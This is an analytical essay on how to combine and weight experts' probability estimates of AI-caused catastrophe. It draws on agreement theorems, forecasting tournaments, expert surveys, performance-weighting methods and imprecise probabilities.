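Averaging leaves each expert's opinion unchanged. Experts could instead discuss the question and revise their estimates, and if they all reached the same number, there would be no need to pool. In theory, ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs should reach agreement this way. But when experts and superforecasters spent months discussing AI risk, their estimates hardly changed.

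### Why ideal reasoners must agree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under three conditions, two people must have equal credences even if they have seen different evidence, so they can't "agree to disagree". The first condition is that they have a common prior, meaning that they would give every event the same probability if they had the same information. The second is that they update by Bayes' rule. The third is that their current credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

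To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in a catastrophe is 20% and Ben's is 5%, and let M stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Ann might have made any of several private observations consistent with M. Since her credence is common knowledge, it must be 20% whichever one she made. Someone who knew only M would average over those observations and arrive at 20%. But the same reasoning about Ben's observations gives 5%. With a common prior there is only one probability of catastrophe given M, so the two figures can't differ.

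John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people can reach this agreement. If there are finitely many things they might have observed, and they take turns stating their credences, each updating on what the other has just said, they will agree after a finite number of turns. This can beat averaging, as it does for the card players with the jack, queen and king. Once A announces a 50% chance that C will win, B can work out that C has the king and says 100%, and A then agrees.

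The number experts agree on can also lie outside the range of their original estimates. Suppose the two experts who each moved from 1% to 10% on independent evidence both know that the other started at 1%. When the first says 10%, the second can work out how strong the first's evidence must be and moves to 55%. The first then does the same, whereas any average of their original estimates would have been 10%.

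But people can also agree too early. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a coin, look only at their own, and state how likely it is that the coins match. Each says 50% whichever side came up, so they agree, but neither learns anything about the other's coin. If they had shown each other the coins, they would have known whether they matched. Such people always reach agreement by exchanging numbers, but they can be sure of using everything they know only if they exchange the evidence itself.

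Real experts may not meet Aumann's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to establish what everyone honestly believes. Robin Hanson proved in 2002 that if people meet conditions like Aumann's, Ann can't foresee whether Ben's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just announced. If she could, she would already have moved her own estimate in that direction. But anyone who has followed the AI debate can predict that the sceptic will reply with the lower number, which is a clear sign that some condition fails.

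### Averaging until everyone agrees

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simpler model of discussion in 1974. Each person replaces her credence with a weighted average of everyone's credences, including her own, then repeats this with the same weights. Suppose one expert starts at 10% and gives her colleague's credence a weight of 20%, while he starts at 50% and gives hers a weight of 40%. After one round they are at 18% and 34%, and with further rounds both approach about 23%.

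| Round | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 34% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 27.6% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Limit | 23.3% | 23.3% |

The limit is a linear pool of the original credences, with two thirds of the weight on the first expert. In general, if wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, the final weights satisfy

πⱼ = π₁w₁ⱼ + π₂w₂ⱼ + … + πₙwₙⱼ

A person therefore has a lot of influence if influential people trust her. This lets the analyst find weights for a linear pool without choosing them herself.

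The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981) that the members are rationally committed to the consensus. Someone who claims to respect a colleague's judgment but refuses to move towards it is acting as if that judgment deserved no weight.

That is a good argument for revising once, but a weaker one for repeating the process. A second round makes sense if Ann can't judge Carl but trusts Ben, who can, because Ben's revised credence then reflects Carl's opinion. If everyone has already heard and weighed everyone else, a second round counts the same opinions again. Like any linear pool, the consensus also doesn't account for separate evidence.

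Stubborn experts cause a worse problem. If the expert at 90% in the five-expert panel never moves, and each of the others gives her only 1% of the weight, the whole panel eventually reaches 90%. If two camps give each other no weight, each camp reaches its own consensus. In this model, agreement shows only who listened to whom, so it isn't evidence that the agreed figure is accurate.

### When discussion helps

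In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and had them answer each one five times. Some of the students saw other people's estimates between attempts, and their answers became more alike. The average of their answers did not become more accurate, but the students became more confident.

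Researchers often overstate this experiment's result by citing it as proof that social influence ruins the wisdom of crowds. The individuals' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their answers. If the variance shrinks while the mean's error stays the same, the individuals have become more accurate on average, as Simon Farrell pointed out in a reply to Lorenz and colleagues. An analyst who only wants the mean gains nothing from this, however, and may mistake the narrower spread for a sign that the group knows more.

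Discussion can improve estimates more than exchanging numbers does. In a study Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported in 2018, 5,180 people in a Buenos Aires auditorium answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They first answered alone, then formed groups of five and agreed on joint answers to some of the questions. The average of just four groups' joint answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people's original answers. Unlike the students in Zurich, these people could explain their reasoning, so someone who remembered how many floors a tower has could correct four people who were guessing.

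Sharing numbers without discussion sometimes helps too. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that a group's average improved when each person saw the answers of a few others and everyone was equally prominent. The people furthest from the truth tended to revise the most, which moved the average closer to it. When one person's answers were visible to everybody, the group drifted towards that person, right or wrong, much as in DeGroot's model. In the geopolitical tournament that supplied much of the evidence for extremizing, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that people who forecast in teams were more accurate than people who forecast alone.

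The participants in these studies answered questions whose answers were already known or arrived within months. A group member may know a relevant fact about a tower or an election, and a team that argues badly about elections soon finds out. A group discussing human extinction has neither such facts nor such quick feedback to draw on.

### Four months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested discussion on forecasts of AI risk. Its 169 participants worked in four stages from June to October 2022. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

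The organizers offered prizes for well-argued written explanations. They couldn't score forecasts for 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives participants a reason to understand the other side, but it doesn't test how well they predict events.

At the end, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

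Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently looking for clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely the less likely they were to be embarrassed by events. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern is weak evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same forecasts. The same participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, an error that is harder to explain away.

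Some participants blamed the discussion. One recalled that only about a third of the group joined in, and that one member thought extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. A superforecaster who took part complained that the organizers spread everyone's attention over 59 questions, and that the persuasion stages lasted almost three months although most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks. These are a few people's memories, and another participant thought the later discussions were the best.

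The participants may also not have formed their estimates fully independently. The background reading on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%. One participant suspected that others had treated a published estimate of about 10% as the highest they could respectably give. Such anchoring could have kept the experts' estimates close together, but it can't explain the gap between the groups, since the superforecasters had the same reading list and ended with far lower estimates.

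Averaging was still useful in a tournament designed around discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers so far, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, but it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

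### Looking for a question that would settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants, so this group was not a random sample of AI experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

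The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Nearly all of the change in percentage points came from the concerned group. In log-odds, its median moved by 0.29 and the sceptics' by 0.18, which left 92% of the original gap. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to arguments they had heard during the project.

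The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change people's minds about the long-term risk. Suppose a concerned expert is at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, and the crux is whether evaluators will find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. These invented figures show how it might work:

| | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
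| Probability that the answer is yes | 50% | 20% |
| Credence in catastrophe if yes | 26% | 3% |
| Credence in catastrophe if no | 14% | 0.5% |

Neither expert expects her own credence to change on average, but the concerned expert expects the sceptic's to rise to 1.75%, and the sceptic expects the concerned expert's to fall to 16.4%. Both therefore expect the gap to shrink. If the answer turns out to be yes, though, the gap grows from 19 percentage points to 23.

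The researchers expected even the best real cruxes to resolve little of the disagreement. The median pair of participants differed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected one of the best cruxes to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or roughly 5%. This is less surprising than it sounds because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, the two sides would probably disagree less already if one question were likely to remove most of their disagreement.

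The project did narrow down what the disagreement is about. In the tournament, part of the disagreement had seemed to be about whether very capable AI would arrive at all, since superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimates when asked to assume it would arrive by 2070. In the collaboration, both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

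When the question covered the next thousand years and included huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% and 30%. Pooling those figures gives 35% with either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the final medians were 20% and 0.12%, which pool to 10.1% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds. Analysts still have to choose a rule after discussion, but the discussion showed that the choice matters much more for the 2100 question than for the thousand-year one.

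### Anonymous rounds and a book talk

Some of the trouble with open discussion comes from status and conformity. The Delphi method, developed in the mid-twentieth century, is designed to avoid these problems by keeping the experts anonymous. They answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts over three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the results aren't estimates of extinction. Assuming companies and governments took no additional precautions, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophe was at least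 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

After three rounds, the experts largely agreed on who was most vulnerable to the risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. Most expected substantial harm, but they still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and those probabilities affect a mean the most. The questionnaire automatically filled in each expert's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method couldn't, but the 2023 project gives little reason to expect that.

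People changed their views more readily at the Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and then spoke with a moderator who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, Greg Kestin, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 leaving them unchanged.

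| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The rise doesn't show that the audience became more accurate. Everyone could tell from the book's title which way the speaker would argue, and an ideal reasoner would have allowed for that and raised her estimate only if the case was stronger than she had expected. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The pattern by familiarity is more informative. The arguments moved people who hadn't heard them before and had little effect on those who had. Most of the tournament's AI experts and most of the participants in the 2023 collaboration had already heard the arguments.

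### Why the experts didn't converge

One explanation is that the two sides have different priors. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Discussion may not remove this difference, because evidence that both sides interpret the same way shifts their log-odds equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

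The groups also had different standards of evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously. In Bayesian terms, this too is a difference in priors, because a complete prior includes a view on how often convincing arguments lead to false conclusions. If a sceptic thinks clever people would have produced persuasive arguments for catastrophe whether or not it was coming, hearing one gives her no reason to change her estimate. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI discussions on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces the dispute over existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect rather than different moral values.

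Poor discussion probably explains less of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against this explanation in the 2023 collaboration, where participants spent many hours and could summarize each other's arguments well. One reader of the findings did notice that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. But if misunderstanding were the main cause, eight weeks of work on it should have closed more of the gap.

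Why the experts disagree affects how useful an average of their answers is. If they had merely argued badly, better discussion would produce a better estimate, and the current average would be a temporary substitute for it. If their priors differ, the average is a compromise between positions that neither side has been given a reason to change, and it depends on how many people from each side took part.

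Even so, opinions could change quickly. One highly informative crux for both groups in the collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If each person waits for the people she trusts to change their minds first, a few early changes could set off many more, and the survey average could move a long way after very little new evidence about AI.

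## Whose credences should enter the average, and with what weight?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration had equal numbers of concerned participants and sceptics. Another organizer could have chosen a different mix, and any average of the answers would have changed with it. Suppose every concerned participant gives existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and every sceptic gives it 0.12%, which were the two camps' final medians:

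| Concerned share of the panel | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.35% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 20% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the mean rises fourfold, the geometric mean of odds 23-fold, and the median more than 160-fold. For the evenly divided panel, the mean and the geometric mean of odds differ by a factor of six.

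In real surveys, the choice of panel can affect the estimate more than the choice of pooling rule. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction (3%) was about eight times the superforecasters' (0.38%). By comparison, the mean in AI Impacts' surveys was about three times the median in 2023 and less than twice the median in 2024.

### Who answers the survey

AI Impacts received 2,052 replies from the 19,874 addresses in its 2024 survey and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The people most likely to have seen unpublished test results are therefore also the most likely to be missing. It is hard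 to say which way this pushes the average, because frontier staff may expect faster progress than academics do, but those who find the work too dangerous may already have left.

A more common worry is that the nine in ten who didn't reply may fear AI less than those who did, which would make the average too high. The published answers allow a rough check of how much this could matter. Among respondents, 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the invited researchers would be 34%, and the median for the whole group would be below 10%. For their true share to be only 5%, they would have to be about 20 times as likely to reply. Moderate response bias could therefore change the headline median, but only extreme bias would make the concern a fringe view.

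AI Impacts has published a detailed reply to this criticism, based on the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate and a median of 5%. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known they would be asked about extinction. The team wrote to every author it could find, offered payment and sent reminders. 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

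That last figure leaves out people who looked at the questions but answered none, about 15% of those who looked. With 2,778 respondents, that is roughly 490 people. If all of them thought the risk negligible, adding them would move the median only to what is now the 41st percentile of the answers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was still 5%, so the change would probably have been small.

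The team also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers don't drive the median, but weaker evidence of what people who never opened the survey would have answered, since even the respondents with little interest had chosen to take part. The matching medians also raise a question about expertise, because the lowest of the five answer options gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, some researchers may have entered 5% simply to mean "unlikely, but not impossible".

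Other known response biases are small or lower the overall estimate. Women replied at about two thirds of the normal rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. If their average estimate were five percentage points lower than men's, correcting for their lower response rate would reduce the overall mean by less than a fifth of a point. People who were undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so correcting for that would raise the overall estimate.

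A reader's comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying each $100. The 2023 survey paid about $50 per reply, or roughly $139,000 in all. At the higher rate, the same money would pay for about 1,390 replies, or 35% of those invited. Halving the number of replies would make the random error about 40% larger, but that error is already tiny in a survey of this size, and extra replies don't correct a bias in who responds. AI Impacts itself says it could pay some people much more and measure whether their answers differ.

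### People who won't give a number

Some researchers stay out because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. He thought many of them took the danger for granted, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she seldom answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that this favours junior people, who get less email. She also noted that AI Impacts doesn't invite people who publish at the main AI ethics conferences, which leaves a group of specialists in AI's harms with no route into the average. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam,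 took part and later regretted it because he considers the extinction scenarios baseless speculation, but his answer still counts as much as anyone else's in the average.

Abstention is easier to see in a survey of 50 researchers and experts by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The newspaper asked how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance at 60% to 80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little was known to make an estimate.

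A mean can't include experts who decline to give a probability. Suppose 20 of 50 experts say 1%, ten say 70% and 20 decline. The mean of the 30 answers is 24%, and publishing it amounts to assuming that the other 20 would have averaged 24% too. The mean for all 50 could be anywhere from 14.4% to 54.4%, depending on what those 20 would have said if pressed. Entering 50% for each of them would be worse than leaving them out, because someone who thinks the evidence supports no estimate hasn't said that catastrophe is as likely as not.

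AI Impacts defends asking for numbers by arguing that policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a reason to collect estimates, but it doesn't show that people who refuse to give one are less expert than those who agree. A refusal from someone who has studied the question for years may itself be informative.

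### What would an expert on AI catastrophe know?

The writer Richard Hanania asks what an outsider should do with the December 2024 answers, whose quartiles were 1%, 10% and 25%. Someone who trusts only the least worried quarter of the researchers gets at most 1%, and someone who trusts only the most worried quarter gets at least 25%. An outsider would normally look for the real experts among the researchers, but no single profession covers the question.

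Machine-learning researchers seem the natural choice for judging whether AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, because they know how the systems work and which obstacles to progress are serious. But a researcher can publish a paper on image recognition at a leading conference without having thought about what a hostile AI could do, and few of AI Impacts' respondents had studied that question.

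Safety researchers have studied AI risk, including the objections, but the usual argument against giving their estimates extra weight is that people already worried about AI are more likely to enter the field. Suppose one AI researcher in ten thinks catastrophe is likely, and 20% of these people move into safety work, compared with 1% of everyone else. Nearly 70% of safety researchers will then think catastrophe is likely, even if none of them has learned anything from the work. Their high average would reflect who joined the field, so an outsider should learn little from it.

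People who enter a field because they are worried can still become experts in it. A doctor may study a disease because she thinks it dangerous and end up knowing more about it than her colleagues. The average estimate of such a group is suspect, but its members' reasons may be good, and outsiders can examine them. Selection affects other groups too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, and people who think that building advanced AI is reckless have a reason not to build it. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Studying the subject may increase concern, or concerned people may study it more.

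The tournament shows that such selection can affect panels very unevenly. Of its domain experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. If estimates depended only on attendance, the experts' mean could be at most 4.7 times the superforecasters', and only if everyone who had never attended answered 0%. The medians for AI extinction differed by a factor of eight. The comparison is loose, because the limit doesn't apply to medians and the 42% includes experts on subjects other than AI, but it suggests that the movement's presence doesn't fully explain the gap.

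Superforecasters have a verified track record and no career invested in the answer. But most of that record comes from questions about politics and economics that were resolved within a year or so, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that forecasting skill doesn't necessarily transfer between domains. The same paper says that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, so neither group automatically deserves more weight.

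Much of the question falls outside software. In the tournament, extinction meant a population below 5,000, and forecasters argued over whether an AI could reach uncontacted tribes and remote islands, and how armed forces would respond to an attack. Specialists in international security know more about how armed forces would respond than programmers do. Biologists are better placed to judge whether an AI could design a deadly enough pathogen. Some forecasters objected that this would take extensive laboratory work, however intelligent the designer. A panel made up only of AI researchers has to guess at all this, but leaving them out would force biologists and generals to guess at what AI will be able to do.

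*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruits highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. The institute says it is looking for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel's average is a good guide to what policymakers would hear from experts. But prominent experts are not necessarily accurate, and the number recruited from each profession determines that profession's weight in the average. If economists give lower estimates than engineers, doubling the number of economists lowers the mean.

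### Earning weight on questions with known answers

Giving every panel member the same weight is the default, and it is hard to improve on when nobody knows who is better informed. The main alternatives involve testing the experts before assigning weights.

The best-known is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for technical risks such as accidents at nuclear plants. Each expert answers a set of questions to which the analyst knows, or will soon learn, the answers. For every unknown quantity she gives a value she thinks there is a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one she thinks there is a 5% chance of exceeding. Two scores follow from these answers:

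- Her calibration score measures how well the true values fit her ranges. If she is calibrated, 5% of them should fall below her low value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above her high value. The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck.
- Her informativeness score measures how narrow her ranges are compared with a wide background range.

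An expert's weight is the product of her two scores, and the analyst can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is too low. The group's answer is then a linear pool.

Multiplying the scores stops an expert from gaining weight with ranges so wide that they can't miss, but calibration affects the weight far more than informativeness does. Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. The first has two true values below her ranges, two above and eight in each of the two middle intervals, which gives her a calibration score of 0.62. The second is overconfident and has five true values in each of the four intervals, so half fall outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. His score is 0.00014. Even if his ranges were ten times as informative as hers, she would get more than 400 times his weight.

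Performance weights come from the test questions, so checking them on the same questions proves little. Abigail Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation in 2017, calculating the weights from 80% of the questions in each study and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness, compared with 32 of 33 when Colson and Cooke used the same questions for both steps. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, which left out one question at a time, favoured performance weights in only nine of 14 studies, a margin that luck could easily produce.

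The performance-weighted pools got their 26 wins by being narrower. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools but only about three quarters as well calibrated. That tradeoff may suit an engineer who needs a usable range for a valve's lifetime, but it is less attractive for estimating extinction risk, where false confidence is the main thing to fear.

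David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed contribution weights in 2015, which measure how much each person improves the group's forecasts. The analyst scores the crowd's average on past questions with and without that person, and the difference is the person's contribution. Suppose the five-expert panel's credences were about an event whose outcome is now known. If the event didn't happen, the expert at 90% raised the panel's Brier penalty by 0.050. If it happened, she lowered the penalty by 0.284. An expert who always gives the crowd's mean contributes nothing, however accurate the mean is, because removing her leaves it unchanged. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution over many questions is zero or negative and weight the others by the size of their contributions. With 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 questions on current events, this method beat both equal weights and weights based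 on each person's own accuracy.

Both methods need questions that resemble the real one and have known answers. Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used, doesn't, because it scores people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the 0.38% for all superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the top-scoring fifth of experts gave 3%, about a quarter of the median for all experts and close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. Weighting people by reciprocal score would therefore produce low estimates and remove much of the disagreement.

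Some evidence suggests that people with high reciprocal scores also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts to 2100. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and were no better at predicting the experts. They are also a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together. Predicting one's peers takes skill, but that skill could come from shared assumptions as easily as from insight into AI.

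### How well have these groups predicted AI so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions with known answers. But language models scored much higher than either group expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the institute found that superforecasters underestimated this progress more than experts did. According to a machine-written summary in the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

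Experts were still too cautious three years later. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

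This example is less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader of the article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two. Also, a single good model can prove a forecast for the end of 2026 too low within weeks, but nobody can prove it too high until the year is over, so cautious forecasters will tend to be proved wrong first. Still, both groups have erred in the same direction on several benchmarks, and it would be odd to ignore that.

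Suppose a reader had trusted the tournament's two groups equally and now reweights them by Raiffa's rule, in proportion to the probability each gave to what happened. If she counts the AI benchmarks as one event, the experts' weight rises to 72%, and the linear pool of the two extinction medians rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Counting each benchmark separately would shift the weights much more, but the results weren't independent, since they all reflected the same rapid improvement in language models.

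The reweighting also assumes that people who are better at predicting AI's abilities are better at predicting its dangers. In a questionnaire after the tournament, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and that of the 20 or so experts who answered from 2% to 6%. Setting aside the dispute over whether such AI will arrive by 2070 therefore narrows the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, and benchmark scores can't show which group is right about the remaining disagreement.

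Short-range questions about how AI systems behave, or how quickly governments respond to accidents, would be a closer test. But the tournament's most worried participants made fairly ordinary near-term forecasts, so a track record on such questions may not separate them from the sceptics. Two forecasters could correctly predict the same number of small failures each year, while only one of them expects an eventual failure that cannot be contained.

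## Is a range of probabilities a better summary than one number?

An analyst who has to publish one number has to choose weights for the experts, even if the weights are equal. Some philosophers and statisticians would avoid that choice by representing a divided panel with a credal set, which is a set of probability functions used in place of a single one. The simplest version contains only the experts' own credences, which for the five-expert panel are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The other version, called the convex hull, contains every weighted average, or linear pool, of the experts' probability functions. For a single event, the hull includes every probability from the lowest answer to the highest, so this panel's hull runs from 0.1% to 90%.

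The ends of the range can be read as the highest price at which to buy a bet and the lowest price at which to sell it. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler imagine two equally good forecasters who put the chance of rain at 40% and 55%. Both would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if it rains, and both would sell it for 55 cents or more. They disagree about prices in between, and Elkin and Wheeler argue that neither should trade at those prices, because each has learned from an equal that she may be making a losing bet. By the same reasoning, the five-expert panel would pay at most 0.1 cents for a one-euro ticket on catastrophe and sell it for no less than 90 cents.

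### Other ranges that look similar

A confidence interval measures sampling error. If the 1,489 answers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, a 95% confidence interval for their mean would run from about 17% to 19%. The interval would narrow as more people answered, whereas a credal set could only stay the same or grow.

An interquartile range describes the spread of respondents' answers. In the same survey it ran from 1% to 25%, so the middle half of the answers fell between those figures. The range excludes the other half by design, whereas a credal set includes every respondent's answer.

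A credal set also differs from a probability distribution over probabilities, because it assigns no weights to the probabilities in it. Someone who does assign weights, by giving each of the five experts a 20% chance of being right, has a single credence of 23.2% and will bet exactly like anyone else with that credence. Elkin and Pettigrew mention that one could read the hull as uncertainty about the best linear pool, combined with a principle of indifference. That reading brings back a single number, which depends on what one is indifferent about. Treating all possible sets of weights as equally likely gives 23.2%, and treating all probabilities between 0.1% and 90% as equally likely gives 45%.

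### The case for keeping every opinion

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1985 that a single pooled number is not the kind of consensus people need at the start of an inquiry. If two scientists disagree about whether a drug works, they can suspend judgment, rely on what they both accept and run a trial. Suppose instead that one puts the probability that it works at 5% and the other at 20%. If they both adopt 12%, they are switching to a new opinion that neither of them held and no experiment supports, rather than suspending judgment. Levi thought they should suspend judgment about probabilities by treating both 5% and 20% as permissible until further evidence favours one of them.

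Among pooling rules that return a single number, only dictatorships satisfy eventwise independence, zero preservation and external Bayesianity together. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana restate these requirements for sets of probabilities and prove that the convex hull of the experts' probabilities satisfies all three.

The hull satisfies external Bayesianity, since it comes out the same whether the analyst pools before or after updating. The mean does not. When the two experts at 10% and 50% learned the same evidence, their mean ended at 63.2% if the analyst pooled first and 55.4% if the analyst updated first. Their hull runs from 10% to 50% before the evidence and from 30.8% to 80% afterwards, in either order. Updating changes the weights in a linear pool, but this doesn't affect the hull because it contains the results for all possible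 weights.

Part of this success is trivial, since an analyst who never chooses between the experts can't choose inconsistently. But the set also preserves how much the experts disagree, which readers of a survey would want to know. A panel that unanimously says 23.2% has the same mean as the five-expert panel but a very different credal set.

The credal set does not combine the experts' evidence any better than an average does. The two experts who each moved from 1% to 10% had separate evidence that together justified 55%, but their credal set contains only 10%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana count this as an advantage, because evidence that only one person has is not yet common ground. That is reasonable for a group that wants a fair starting point for joint work, but it is little help to an outsider who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is.

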